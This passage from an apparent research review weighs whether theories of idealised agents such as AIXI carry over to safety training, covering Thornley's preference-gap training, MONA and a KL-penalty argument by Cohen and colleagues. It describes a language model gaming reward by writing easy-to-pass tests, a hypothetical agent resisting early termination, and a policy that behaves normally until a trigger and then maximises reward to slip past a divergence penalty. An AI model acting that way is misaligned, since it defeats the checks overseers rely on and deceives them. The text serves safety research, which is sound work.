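$$1+0.9+0.81+0.729\approx 3.44 .$$

An agent that picks each length twice earns 3.8, and one that tosses a coin before every game earns about 3.71 on average.

The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose between lengths at random. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since continued this line of training. The results show that reward can produce the behaviour Thornley wanted, but they don't establish that the agents have gaps in their preferences, because an ordinary maximiser with complete preferences over the whole series would also vary its choices. If AIXI played these games, it would remember its earlier choices, alternate between the lengths and resist anyone who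 tried to end the series early.

Thornley found the design by studying an idealised maximiser, but his training method relies on reward shaping the agent's dispositions. The method therefore works only if the trained agent is unlike AIXI. If the strong claim is true, this kind of training becomes less reliable as agents improve.

### Approval in place of later rewards

*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a short-sighted training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive several steps later. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it is likely to be later.

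In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward if the program passed the tests. Under ordinary training, the model could earn more by writing tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, reward from writing the program no longer reinforced the choice of tests. Ordinary training led to such multi-step exploits, while MONA prevented them. However, MONA also prevents the agent from learning good long-term strategies whose value the overseer fails to see.

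MONA resembles BoMAI, the boxed agent that cares only about the current episode, but is stricter because each step is in effect its own episode. It is better evidence for short-sighted training than for the method of relaxing AIXI's assumptions. Its use of approval is closest to Paul Christiano's earlier proposal for approval-directed agents, and to work on supervising the steps of a model's reasoning instead of its results. Christiano proposed approval as an alternative to agents that pursue goals, so he was avoiding the idealised maximiser rather than starting from it. Two lines of research reached a similar remedy, which suggests that the remedy is sound but also that researchers could have found it without AIXI.

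### Staying close to a trusted policy

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, is the best example of using a theory of ideal agents to make a prediction about current practice. When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model, which imitates people. Cohen and his colleagues argue that this penalty becomes unreliable if the original model is a Bayesian imitator and the agent is advanced enough.

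The reason is the same inequality that protects Bayesian predictors from regret. An imitator cannot be sure what a person would do in a new situation, so it gives some weight to many possible policies. Suppose it gives a weight of $w$ to the policy "behave normally until a certain event, then do whatever earns the most reward in this simple way". The total divergence between that policy and the imitator is then at most

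$$\log_2\frac1w .$$

If the weight is $2^{-20}$, the agent can follow the policy forever and use up only 20 bits in total. A limit of 20 bits may be strict over a single short reply, but it does not constrain an agent that acts for a million steps. No person would have behaved that way, but the imitator did not rule it out.

Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning. They report evidence that the theoretical problem is plausibly relevant in practice, but accept that current systems are too weak to show it exactly. Their theoretical remedy is to forbid anything that the trusted person *might not* do, which requires an imitator that can represent its uncertainty instead of averaging over it. The argument came from the study of AIXI-like agents, and it concerns a safeguard that companies already used. The experiment gives the argument some support, but whether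 it applies to trained networks as well as ideal Bayesian imitators depends on how Bayesian these networks are, which is unsettled.

Hudson also designed his corrigibility transformation by reasoning about idealised agents and tested it on real language models. But he described the new goal in a prompt, so his results show only that the models could follow the description, not whether training would give a model that goal.

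### What AIXI Labs plans to test

AIXI Labs wants to turn its theory into experiments more systematically. Its July 2026 announcement reports no experimental results. At the time, its fellows were working on the foundations of agency and reinforcement learning theory, and it planned to focus more on empirical work from the next round of fellowships. It intends to train models that display particular kinds of misalignment, build practical versions of cautious agents such as those Cohen designed, and look for ways its own safeguards fail.

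In the comments, a reader suggested updating Monte Carlo AIXI by having a language model propose the available actions and write programs that define the reward. AIXI Labs replied that it already had roughly this idea, under the name MC-AIXI-LLM. Such a system would plan explicitly for reward, so researchers could see whether the failures that theorists proved for AIXI also appear in a system with realistic knowledge and limited computing power. They could also test whether a mentor or a pessimistic estimate of reward prevents those failures.

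That experiment would be more relevant to the modest stance than to the strong claim. Its designers would have built in the pursuit of reward, so it couldn't show that ordinary training produces it. To test the strong claim, researchers would have to give systems trained in the usual way longer tasks and check whether they begin to act on the reward signal even where it conflicts with everything else that training encouraged.

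AIXI Labs thinks its safeguards are likely to succeed only if advanced AI takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment is easy, and it is not sure of either. It also warns that visible progress on safer agents can tempt a safety organisation to pursue results that look good. It hopes instead to find evidence that would be surprising without its theory. The most direct support for the claim that results about idealised agents carry over to trained systems would be a surprising prediction, made in advance and confirmed on a system that nobody had designed to resemble AIXI.
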